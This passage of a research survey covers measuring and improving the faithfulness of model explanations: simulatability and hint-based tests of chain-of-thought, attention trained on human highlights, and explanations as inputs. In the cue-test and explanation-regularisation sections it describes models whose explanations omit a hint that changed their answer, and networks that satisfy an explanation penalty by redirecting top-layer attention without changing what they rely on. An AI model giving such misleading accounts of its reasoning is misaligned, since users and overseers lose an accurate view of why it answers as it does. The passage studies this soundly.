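The second case must be similar to the first, or the test won't measure whether the explanation shows how the model decides. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. This explanation doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, since that depends on the weight it would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues mostly used pairs of real records that differed in at most two details, 7,000 pairs in all.

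Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

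If an explanation helps predict a model's behavior, that doesn't by itself show that it came from the model's own decision process, because any sensible argument for the answer might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain in prediction was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Own explanations also did better in the other four families, by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. This consistent advantage is better evidence of faithfulness than the total gain, but it is only about a tenth as large. Mayne and colleagues also suggest using the gain as a reward in training.

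### Comparing attributions with the model's own words

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used simulatability to compare attributions with explanations that models write themselves. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. Three small open models answered the questions. GPT-5-mini, the judge, predicted each model's answer to the second question in a pair, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to the first.

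Hong and Roth computed the attributions by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. They put the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on…") or had another language model rewrite it more fluently. The models' own explanations were either a chain of thought or a short justification written after the answer. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

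| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Top sentence, in a template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word, in a template | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Top word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

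More fluent wording didn't help, and single words barely helped. A random sentence from the passage gave only 4.5 points for Llama, much less than the top sentence.

However, these gains may come more from what the explanations reveal about the passage than from what they reveal about the models. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for the judge contain both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes or describes the passage therefore gives the judge information it needs for the second question, even if it doesn't show how the model decides. In one of their examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the judge first guesses 1890. It correctly switches to "not answerable" when the chain of thought mentions that the passage discusses only an Office of *Western* Medicine, which anyone could learn by reading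 the passage.

Swapping explanations between models supports the same conclusion. When the judge predicted a model's answers from another model's chain of thought, it gained at least 79% as much as it did from the model's own. Hong and Roth agree that information about the task accounts for most of the effect.

They also ran a test in which this kind of leak matters less. They trained a smaller model, which could read the passage, to imitate each larger model with or without its explanations. Training on Llama's chains of thought raised exact matches by 15.3 points and training on Mistral's raised them by 3.3, while training on the templates made almost no difference or slightly lowered them. The choice of judge also mattered. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, Llama's gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from its chain of thought was still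 17.9.

### Adding a hint

In the tests so far, nobody knows the true reason for the model's answer. A cue test supplies one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the steps:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask the question again with a hint at a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
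3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to B. Nothing else in the question changed, so the hint must have influenced the answer.
4. Another language model checks whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

For three small models, at least 80% of explanations failed this test on every dataset and with every type of hint. Zaman and Srivastava think the test is too strict, because an explanation can leave something out and still be accurate in what it includes. They had the models answer each question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor hint rose to about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when hints were hidden in formatting or metadata.

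They also replaced chains of thought that had failed the test with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the chains of thought had influenced those answers even though they never mentioned the hint. This is a fair argument against calling such explanations worthless. But a user normally reads one explanation, not 16, and will be misled about why the model gave its answer if that explanation omits the reason the answer changed.

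The results also depend on what counts as admitting the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three checks to the same 10,276 answers from 12 models. A search for set phrases found that 74.4% of the explanations acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of language models to catch what the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each explanation treated the hint as a *reason* rather than just mentioning it, and found that 69.7% did. For hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, the panel's figure was 97.3% and Claude's was 53.9%. One model ranked first of the 12 by one check and seventh by another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) leaves cue tests out of its comparison for this reason.

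Claude's figures also vary by type of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which reports on the same answers, they range from 35.5% for hints that press the model to be consistent to 79.4% for hints that involve unethical behaviour. Cue tests may also become less useful over time. Mayne and colleagues point out that these tests work only when a hint changes the answer, and that hints change newer models' answers less often.

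| Test | What a good result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, token F1, intersection over union | People find the explanation convincing, or would mark the same words | Whether the model used those reasons |
| Sufficiency | The marked words alone keep the model confident | Whether it would be just as confident with no words at all, unless researchers check |
| Comprehensiveness | Removing the marked words lowers the model's confidence | Whether the missing information or the odd shortened text caused the fall |
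| Simulatability | The explanation helps predict the model's other answers | Whether it reflects the model's own process, unless it helps more than another model's explanation |
| Cue test | The explanation admits an influence that researchers planted | Whether it admits influences that nobody planted |
| Replacing the chain of thought with dots | The answer depends on the text | Whether the text gives all the reasons |

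## Does a model trained on highlights come to rely on the words people rely on?

Training on highlights makes a model's explanations more convincing. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), Strout, Zhang and Mooney compared two networks that classify film reviews. Both give every sentence a weight and predict the label from the weighted total. One learned its weights from human highlights, using the two-step method of Zhang and colleagues, and the other learned them from the labels alone. Crowd workers saw two copies of each review, each marked with one network's three highest-weighted sentences, and chose the copy whose marked sentences better supported the label. On the 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly, the workers preferred the sentences from the network trained on highlights 43% of the time and those from the other network 20% of the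 time, and rated the two equal in the remaining cases.

The ordinary network often picked sentences about the plot. For one positive review, its top sentence was about the limits of New York society, while the network trained on highlights chose "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

The workers knew nothing about how either network decided, so they could judge only plausibility. Strout and colleagues also looked at the reviews that both networks got wrong (only about nine, judging by the accuracies they report). In those reviews, the network trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the ordinary network more often picked sentences that supported the right one. We can't tell from the workers' preferences whether the network trained on highlights was marking the evidence that had misled it, which would be faithful, or had become good at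 finding convincing sentences for any label.

### The hate-speech figures

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* claims that its method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), produces explanations that are more faithful as well as more human-like. SRA trains one attention head in BERT to match the highlights in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. The table compares SRA with some earlier models. "Overlap" is the score based on intersection over union. "Ranking" measures how well an attribution ranks the highlighted words above the others, with a perfect score of 1.

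| Model | Attribution | Overlap | Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels only | LIME | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, highlights (SRA) | Attention | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Recurrent network, labels only | Attention | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent network, labels only | LIME | 0.162 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
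| Recurrent network, highlights | Attention | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent network, highlights | LIME | 0.174 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |

SRA's overlap of 0.539 is more than twice the best earlier score, 0.222, but its ranking score is slightly below that of BERT's ordinary attention.

SRA does slightly worse than ordinary attention on one measure of faithfulness and better on the other. Removing the words that SRA marks lowers the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary attention. Sufficiency improves from 0.057 to −0.013, so the model is very slightly more confident with the marked words alone than with the whole post. But LIME already scored 0.008 on an ordinary BERT. An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency reflects how the *unmarked* words affect the prediction, and these words may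 help on one post and mislead on another. The explanations have become much more human-like, but these figures don't show that they have become more faithful.

The results on Portuguese comments don't support the claim any better. SRA scored 0.454 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.909 for LIME on the same base network and 0.846 for SHAP, another widely used attribution method. Part of this gap may be because LIME and SHAP work by removing words, which gives them an advantage on deletion tests like this one.

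One example in the paper shows how human-like attention can fail as an explanation. A post used a slur in a friendly way, and the model correctly labelled it as not offensive. The trained head put 99% of its attention on the slur. The researchers suggest this may help the model distinguish friendly uses from attacks. But as an explanation, it points to the best evidence against the model's answer. The researchers trained the head only on highlights from offensive and hateful posts, so it may simply have learned to find the words that people mark in such posts, whatever label the rest of the network predicts.

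An obvious check is to apply a different attribution method to the trained model. The researchers report LIME and SHAP scores for other models, but for SRA they report only scores for the attention they had trained. The table does allow this check for the recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word. Training its attention on highlights raised the ranking score for attention from 0.643 to 0.841, but raised the score for LIME only from 0.650 to 0.685.

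### Local and global attributions

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, made this check systematically. They distinguish local attributions, which describe a single layer of the network, from global ones, which follow the contribution of each input word through all the layers. Attention in the top layer is local. Attention rollout is a global method that combines the attention weights of every layer:

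$$R = \tilde{A}_L\,\tilde{A}_{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Here *A* with the index *l* is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, and *L* is the number of layers. The identity matrix *I* is there because each layer also passes on the numbers it received for each word.

Top-layer attention and rollout can give sharply different scores. Suppose a review calls a film "enchanting" and names a famous studio, and the model has learned that the studio's name usually goes with good reviews. In the top layer, the model gives 90% of its attention to the position of "enchanting" and 10% to the position of the studio's name. But in the layer below, the position of "enchanting" took 80% of its content from the studio's name and 20% from its own word. Top-layer attention therefore gives "enchanting" a score of 0.9. Rollout, leaving out the identity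 matrix, gives it 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and gives the studio's name 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82.

Ferreira and colleagues trained a relative of BERT to classify 6,920 short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They tried three attributions in the explanation loss: top-layer attention, attention rollout, and the input gradient multiplied by the input, which is also global. They then examined the trained networks with all three and with methods they had not used in training. Two of these, ALTI and DecompX, are global methods that cover more of the network's computation than attention weights do.

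They also compared two ways of training. Joint training, the usual approach, adds the explanation loss to the task loss. Constrained training requires the explanation loss to be low:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{task loss}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{explanation loss}(\theta) \leq b$$

They set the limit *b* close to the lowest value that a network reached when they trained it on the explanation loss alone.

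The table gives averages over 15 runs, each with a different random seed. The agreement scores estimate how often an attribution ranks a randomly chosen marked word above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so chance is 50. The last column gives F1 for the labels on test extracts from the same source as the training data. F1 is close to accuracy here because the two labels are about equally common.

| Training | Agreement: top-layer attention | Agreement: rollout | Agreement: ALTI | Agreement: DecompX | F1 for labels |
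|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Joint, with attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Joint, with rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 |
| Constrained, with attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Constrained, with rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |

Joint training with attention raised the agreement between attention and the highlights from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement between DecompX and the highlights barely changed, going from 58.5 to 58.4. When Ferreira and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found a change only in the top one.

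An average could stay the same even if the network had switched to different words, so they also compared the order in which each method ranked the words. For every method except attention, the rankings for a trained and an ordinary network were about as similar as those for two ordinary networks with different seeds. They repeated the measurements on 50 business reviews from Yelp. Agreement for attention rose from 51.9 to 69.7, while agreement for DecompX went from 59.5 to 59.1.

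The evidence is slightly mixed, because agreement for ALTI rose by 5.5 points. ALTI and DecompX were the most faithful methods in Ferreira and colleagues' deletion tests, so this rise deserves some weight. Their results may differ because ALTI is built around the attention part of each layer, whereas DecompX also includes the other parts. The rise is still small compared with the 43 points for attention.

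### How a model can satisfy the penalty without changing what it uses

In the studio example, an explanation loss on top-layer attention would already be small, because 90% of that attention is on "enchanting", the word a person would mark. The model could still base its answer on the studio's name, because the layer below has copied information about the name into the position of "enchanting", and the loss doesn't penalize that copying.

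Training makes whatever small changes reduce the total loss. Because a transformer mixes information between words, its top layer can often take the same information from a different position. Redirecting the top layer's attention then lowers the explanation loss while barely raising the task loss, whereas changing how the lower layers process the text could make correct answers wrong. Ferreira and colleagues call redirecting attention in this way "hacking" the explanation loss, though it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

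They also explain mathematically why a global attribution is harder to satisfy in this way. Let *R* with the index *l* be the rollout up to layer *l*. Each layer's rollout builds on the one below:

$$R_l = \tilde{A}_l\,R_{l-1}$$

When the training procedure calculates how to change the parameters θ, this product gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial R_l}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \tilde{A}_l}{\partial \theta}\,R_{l-1} + \tilde{A}_l\,\frac{\partial R_{l-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

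The first term concerns the attention weights of layer *l* itself, and it is the only term in a penalty on top-layer attention. The second term contains the same two terms for the next layer down, and so on to the input, so a penalty on rollout applies to the attention weights in every layer. A penalty on top-layer attention can also change the lower layers, because their output affects the top layer's weights, but it doesn't require their attention to match the highlight.

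Some researchers have argued that attention weights can't reliably explain a model's prediction if very different weights produce similar results. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) defends attention against this argument, partly with evidence that the weights a network learns in ordinary training are coherent. That defence doesn't carry over easily to supervised attention, because an explanation loss moves the weights towards the highlight whether or not this helps with the task.

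*Learning to Explain* (2026) argues that deletion tests can underrate important words, because when researchers remove a word, other pathways in the network may keep the prediction the same. The paper therefore uses agreement with human highlights as its measure instead, and trains a separate network to predict the highlights from a model's attention patterns. The criticism of deletion tests is fair, but agreement with human highlights doesn't show what the model relies on. The separate network can learn to predict the highlights even when the model's predictions depend on something else.

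### Forcing a deeper change

Joint training with rollout hardly changed anything. Even rollout's own agreement rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. The explanation loss stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that a network could reach by training on that loss alone. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen the weight λ and the other settings by the task loss, as researchers usually do. Raising λ far enough lowered the explanation loss but increased the task loss.

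Constrained training with rollout produced a deeper change. Agreement rose to 89.1 for rollout, 87.9 for ALTI and 76.9 for DecompX, with increases in layers throughout the network. So training can make a model rely more on the words people mark. But label F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1. It also fell on out-of-domain data, for example from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp reviews and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon reviews. Constrained training with input gradients was unstable, and only about one run in three reduced both losses. Its average F1 on a set of long film reviews was 75.8, compared with 91.0 for ordinary training.

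Joint training with attention, by contrast, slightly improved performance out-of-domain. On the long film reviews, F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer runs turned out badly. Greater reliance on the words people mark, which earlier researchers credited for such gains, seems unlikely to be the cause here. The networks that improved showed little sign of it, and those that did rely more on these words lost accuracy.

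Accuracy may have fallen because many words outside the highlights are legitimate evidence, and a model that ignores them loses information. Zaidan and colleagues had found such evidence in film reviews. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues may have worked so well on Decoy MNIST because a network could ignore the grey squares and still identify the digit from the rest of the image. Input gradients also pass through the whole network, so changing only the top layer's attention would not have been enough to satisfy the penalty.

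### Leaving attributions out of the loss

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, avoid the problem by training on the highlighted text itself. They don't want to teach a model to "tweak the explainer", so their loss contains no attribution. It compares the model's score for the correct label on the highlighted words alone with its scores on random selections of words from the same text:

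$$-\log \frac{e^{s(h)}}{e^{s(h)} + e^{s(r_1)} + e^{s(r_2)}}$$

*s* is the model's score for the correct label, *h* is the human highlight, and the two *r*s are random selections. If all three selections score the same, the loss is 1.10. If the highlight scores 2 points more than each random selection, the loss is 0.24. The training thus rewards a model for finding more evidence in the words people marked than in other words. This resembles the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues, which also act on the model's behaviour.

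Resck and colleagues trained models with different balances between this loss and the task loss, then examined them with LIME and SHAP, which were not used in training. With LIME, the explanations became more human-like in all nine combinations of three kinds of classifier and three datasets, mostly by a small amount. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the ranking score on HateXplain rose by 1.1 points (on a scale of 100) and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The gain was 3.3 points when they excluded posts whose explanations already matched the highlights perfectly. The largest gain was 7.0 points, for a simple word-count model whose accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

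These gains are more informative than a rise in trained attention, because the loss didn't target LIME's scores. They are still weak evidence that the models changed which words they rely on, because Resck and colleagues picked the models for this comparison by hand from graphs of the test results, which tends to make small gains look larger.

They also describe their method as preserving faithfulness. Sufficiency improved in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 0.40, and stayed the same in the other two. But their training includes short fragments of text, and Hase and colleagues found that training on shortened texts can change scores on such tests considerably. Comprehensiveness fell in six of the nine combinations, though by no more than 0.10.

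For the language models, Resck and colleagues trained only the final classification layer on the new loss. This training could not move misleading computations into the lower layers, but it also could only change how the classifier used the information those layers had already extracted. That may be why the effects were small.

### Training for faithfulness as well

Another response is to reward faithfulness directly. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, trained BERT to select sentences as an explanation and predict a label at the same time. The importance of the sentences entered into the calculation of the label. Human highlights showed the model which sentences to select, and three further objectives rewarded other properties:

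- **Faithfulness:** the model should give the same answer from the selected sentences alone, and a different answer from the remaining ones. The reward also discourages it from selecting too many or too few sentences.
- **Data consistency:** the sentence scores should stay about the same when the researchers mask a few random words.
- **Confidence indication:** the sentence scores should make it possible to predict how confident the model is in its label.

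The results on FEVER, where the model judges whether a text supports or refutes a claim, show that a model can select nearly the same sentences as people without relying on them more than on the rest of the text. When the model was trained with human highlights but none of the further objectives, the sentences it selected matched the human ones closely (F1 of 93.9). But it gave its original answer in 85.1% of cases when it was given only the selected sentences, and equally often when it was given only the others.

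With the faithfulness objective added, the share of cases where the selected sentences alone produced the same answer rose to 97.4%. The share where the model kept its answer without them fell only to 83.6%, and was 91.3% on film reviews, so the model seldom needed the selected sentences. Atanasova and colleagues point out that texts in both datasets often contain several possible explanations, so the remaining sentences may be good evidence too.

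They also suspected that the model was taking a shortcut, and a second test supports this. Given only the claim, without the text used to check it, the model still got 75.7% of the labels right, compared with 89.4% with the full input. A model can't verify a claim without evidence, so it must have learned patterns in how people wrote true and false claims. It could therefore select the same sentences a person would and still base much of its answer on how the claim is worded.

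Atanasova and colleagues report that the further objectives reduced this reliance on the claim. With the data-consistency objective, F1 on claims alone fell from 75.6 to 68.2, but accuracy barely changed, from 75.7% to 75.6%. The faithfulness objective lowered accuracy on claims alone to 73.9%. In a dataset of questions about short texts, accuracy without the text fell from 63.5% to between 60.1% and 61.4% with any one of the objectives. Most of the shortcut remained after these reductions.

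The objectives didn't replace human highlights either. When the model trained with all three objectives but no highlights, its agreement with the human sentences was 57.3 on FEVER, compared with 93.9 with highlights, and 37.4 on the questions, compared with 78.3. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that a model needs human highlights to learn to answer for the right reasons. Their results show that rewarding faithfulness won't by itself make a model select the sentences people select. It's less certain that the highlights gave the model the right reasons, given how well it could answer from the claim alone.

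### Small models and few tasks

Nearly all of these experiments used BERT, its relatives or simpler networks, which are far smaller than today's leading language models. They covered film reviews and other opinions, hate speech, fact-checking and questions about short texts. Ferreira and colleagues tested one pre-trained network on only one task, though they think other tasks are unlikely to give different results. ALTI and DecompX need too much computing power for long reviews, so the out-of-domain results for these two methods come only from the 50 Yelp reviews, which a language model marked and the researchers then corrected.

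Annotators also highlight different words, so "the words people rely on" is a less definite target than these methods assume. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports agreement of 0.49 between annotators on the HateXplain highlights, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. SRA trained on the words that at least half of the annotators had marked, so its target may differ from what any one person marked.

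None of these text experiments included a planted misleading feature like the grey squares Ross and colleagues used. With ordinary film reviews and social media posts, nobody knows in advance which words a model uses, so the conclusions depend on attributions and deletion tests, which have faults.

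## When do human explanations improve a model's decisions?

Researchers can tell whether explanations improve a model's answers by counting the correct ones, which is easier than checking whether the model relies on different words. The results vary widely, partly because of how researchers use the explanations and partly because of what the explanations contain. On film reviews, human highlights raised accuracy for Zaidan and colleagues but lowered it for Ferreira and colleagues, who forced a network to rely on the highlighted words.

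### Inputs, targets and priors

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes three roles for an explanation. It can be an input, which the model reads together with the question. It can be a target, which the model learns to produce along with the label. Or it can be a prior, which makes training favour some models over others regardless of how well they fit the labels. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues is a prior because it favours networks that ignore the marked features.

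Each role has a drawback. Several teams had trained models to write explanations as targets, and none improved accuracy on the task itself. Hase and Bansal find it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without getting better at the task. Using an explanation as a prior requires a rule for turning it into a constraint on the model, which is simple for a marked pixel but hard for a sentence. Using explanations as inputs requires someone to write one for each new question, and those explanations usually reveal the answer.

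Hase and Bansal prefer inputs, but they avoid this problem by reusing old explanations. For each new question, a retriever searches the explanations that people wrote for the training examples, and the model reads the most relevant ones. In the simplest version, the probability of a label *y* for a question *x* is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e)$$

where *e* is a retrieved explanation and *p*(*e* | *x*) is the weight that the retriever gives it. Suppose the retriever finds two explanations and weights them 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 90% after reading the first and 40% after reading the second, the result is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

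### A task that needs explanations

To find out when this works, Hase and Bansal invented a task in which explanations should help. Each input is a sequence of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. The first two numbers determine which pair to compare. For example, one sequence starts with 962 and 1, and the explanation for 962 is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). If the second number is 1, the model should compare the 80s with the 40s, and if it is 2, the 17s with the 27s. Here the second number is 1, and the sequence contains two 80s and one 40, so its label is 1.

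The task had 500 such lists, with ten training sequences for each. RoBERTa got about 62% of the test sequences right when it trained on labels alone and over 98% with retrieved explanations. Even with ten times as many training sequences, it reached only 87% without explanations. But when the task had only a few rules and many examples of each, RoBERTa learned the rules from the labels, so explanations didn't help.

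The retriever also needs a way to match explanations to questions. When Hase and Bansal removed the first number from each sequence, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

The explanations did not steer the model away from an accidental pattern, which is what people most often want them to do. In one version, the relevant comparison and the irrelevant one always agreed during training but not during testing. Test accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model gets if it answers 1 whenever either comparison favours 1. Explanations that listed only the two relevant numbers also failed, even when the comparisons agreed only by chance. A person would read such a list as an instruction to count those two numbers, but RoBERTa processed them as two more numbers at the end of the sequence.

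On real data, Hase and Bansal found no statistically significant gain from retrieval at any training set size. They tested e-SNLI and two datasets, TACRED and SemEval, in which the model identifies the relation between two things named in a sentence. Doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, without explanations, raised accuracy by 1.3 points. TACRED and SemEval were a hard test because they had only 169 and 203 explanations, but e-SNLI had more than half a million. Retrieval may have failed on e-SNLI because most explanations are too specific to help with other sentence pairs. For example, knowing that yards seldom contain race tracks doesn't help with a pair about a man on a couch.

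### Copying highlights exactly

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied highlights on e-SNLI, FEVER and MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages. They first tested an ordinary BERT on the highlighted text alone, to see how much a model could gain if it found exactly the words that people mark. Then they trained selectors together with classifiers that see only the selected words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

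| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, human highlights only | Selector trained to copy highlights | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, the human highlights removed distracting text and raised accuracy by almost six points. But training the selector to copy them didn't produce this gain. A selector trained without highlights had an agreement score (F1) of 22.2 with the human highlights and an accuracy of 67.2%. Training on the highlights raised agreement to 46.5, but accuracy barely changed, at 67.0%. On e-SNLI, agreement rose from 40.6 to 58.7 and accuracy fell by about a point.

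One reason is that the usual loss treats all mistakes in copying the highlights alike. Carton and colleagues randomly altered the MultiRC highlights and found that missing words did much more harm than extra ones. Removing about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated the highlights' advantage over the full text, while adding one unhighlighted word for every highlighted one had a much milder effect.

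Highlights also differ in how much usable information they carry. BERT got 26% of the MultiRC examples wrong when given only the highlight. It would have answered about a quarter of these correctly from the full text, so the highlight caused those errors.

Carton and colleagues therefore tried variants that penalised missed words more heavily than extra ones, selected whole sentences, or tagged words as important instead of hiding the others. The best variant on MultiRC did all three and found 78% of the words people had marked, compared with 53% for plain copying. However, more than half of the words it selected were unmarked. A fourth idea, ignoring the highlights that led BERT to wrong answers, didn't help on any dataset, perhaps because it left less training data.

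The best variants gained 3 points over ordinary BERT on MultiRC, 1 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, and the last gain was not statistically significant. These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because each comes from the best of 36 or 72 trained models. The gains also come with a loss of faithfulness. When the other words are tagged rather than hidden, the classifier can still use all of them, so the selected words no longer show all the information it had.

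### Small gains in language inference

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT's attention on e-SNLI. They used both the highlights and the free-text explanations, counting a word in the premise or hypothesis as marked if it also appeared in the explanation and wasn't very common. Training three heads in the last layer worked better than training all twelve. The table gives average accuracy over 25 runs.

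| Test data | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard: pairs that a model got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI, matched: pairs from a different dataset | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MNLI, mismatched: further pairs from that dataset | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS: pairs for which simple rules about sentence structure fail | 56.83 | 58.42 |
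| ANLI: pairs designed to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains were larger out-of-domain than on SNLI, except on ANLI, where neither model did better than guessing. LIREx, a more elaborate system that writes explanations, instead gained a full point on SNLI but lost 0.85 points on MNLI when Stacey and colleagues rebuilt it with BERT models.

To test whether the choice of words mattered, Stacey and colleagues also trained BERT on shuffled explanations, which marked the same number of words at random. Accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.50%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. So the gain came from information in the human explanations, not just from constraining the attention weights.

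The explanations may have helped by making BERT use the premise more. In ordinary BERT, the premise received about 23% of the last layer's attention (counting the separator token after it), and training all twelve heads raised this to 51%. A model that uses the premise more should depend less on giveaway words in the hypothesis, such as "nobody", which would fit the larger gain on SNLI-hard. But this evidence comes only from attention, and Ferreira and colleagues saw out-of-domain gains in networks whose reliance on the marked words barely increased.

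DeBERTa, a stronger model, gained only 0.1 points on SNLI, from 92.59% to 92.69%.

The three studies of e-SNLI drew different conclusions from similar results. With the full training set, explanations raised accuracy by 0.35 points in Hase and Bansal's study, 0.4 in Carton and colleagues' and 0.40 in Stacey and colleagues'. Only the last gain was statistically significant, but Stacey and colleagues averaged over 25 runs, which makes small differences easier to detect. Explanations probably improve accuracy on this dataset, but by less than half a point.

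### Six datasets and four models

Kamp and colleagues compared the effects of highlights across 14 tasks and four models. The tasks, including variants, came from HateXplain, e-SNLI, film reviews, sentences that may contain an argument about a controversial topic, and two older datasets in which the label records whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name. The models were BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and two small text-generating models, Pythia and GPT-Neo.

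They measured learning from highlights with two ratios:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\text{label F1 with attention trained on highlights}}{\text{label F1 with ordinary training}}$$

$$\text{TC} = \frac{\text{F1 of a model trained to find the marked words}}{\text{F1 of giving every word the more common answer}}$$

An AR of 1.14 means highlights raised the F1 for labels by 14%. In the table, "consistently" means the improvement held across a 95% confidence interval, which is rough because Kamp and colleagues ran each model only three times. The last two columns give AR for finding arguments on topics in the training data and on new topics.

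| Model | Tasks improved on average (of 14) | Improved consistently | AR, same topics | AR, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Fewer than one in five combinations of model and task improved consistently, and a few became consistently worse. BERT was the only model that improved on new topics. Its F1 rose substantially, from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached on familiar topics, but one model's improvement doesn't support a general claim that highlights help out-of-domain.

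The largest AR was 1.22, for ModernBERT on HateXplain. Its F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without highlights, so part of this gain may just have made up for poor ordinary training. On HateXplain, marking every word that any annotator had chosen generally worked better than marking only the words they all chose. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones.

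Contrary to their expectations, Kamp and colleagues found no clear evidence that highlights help most when they are highly informative, that is, when the marked words alone are sufficient for the model. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient highlights tended to have a higher AR, but with so few datasets the correlation could easily be due to chance. The other models showed little or no relation. Sufficiency was also unrelated to TC, so informative highlights weren't easier to find.

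On single examples, models were more often right when the marked words were not sufficient, which the researchers did not expect. This is partly a result of calculating sufficiency from the probability of the correct label instead of the label the model chose. Higher scores mean the words are less sufficient, and a score above 0.5 is possible only if the full text gives the correct label a probability above 50%, in which case the model's answer is right. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about which highlights are worth training on.

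### When the explanation contains the answer

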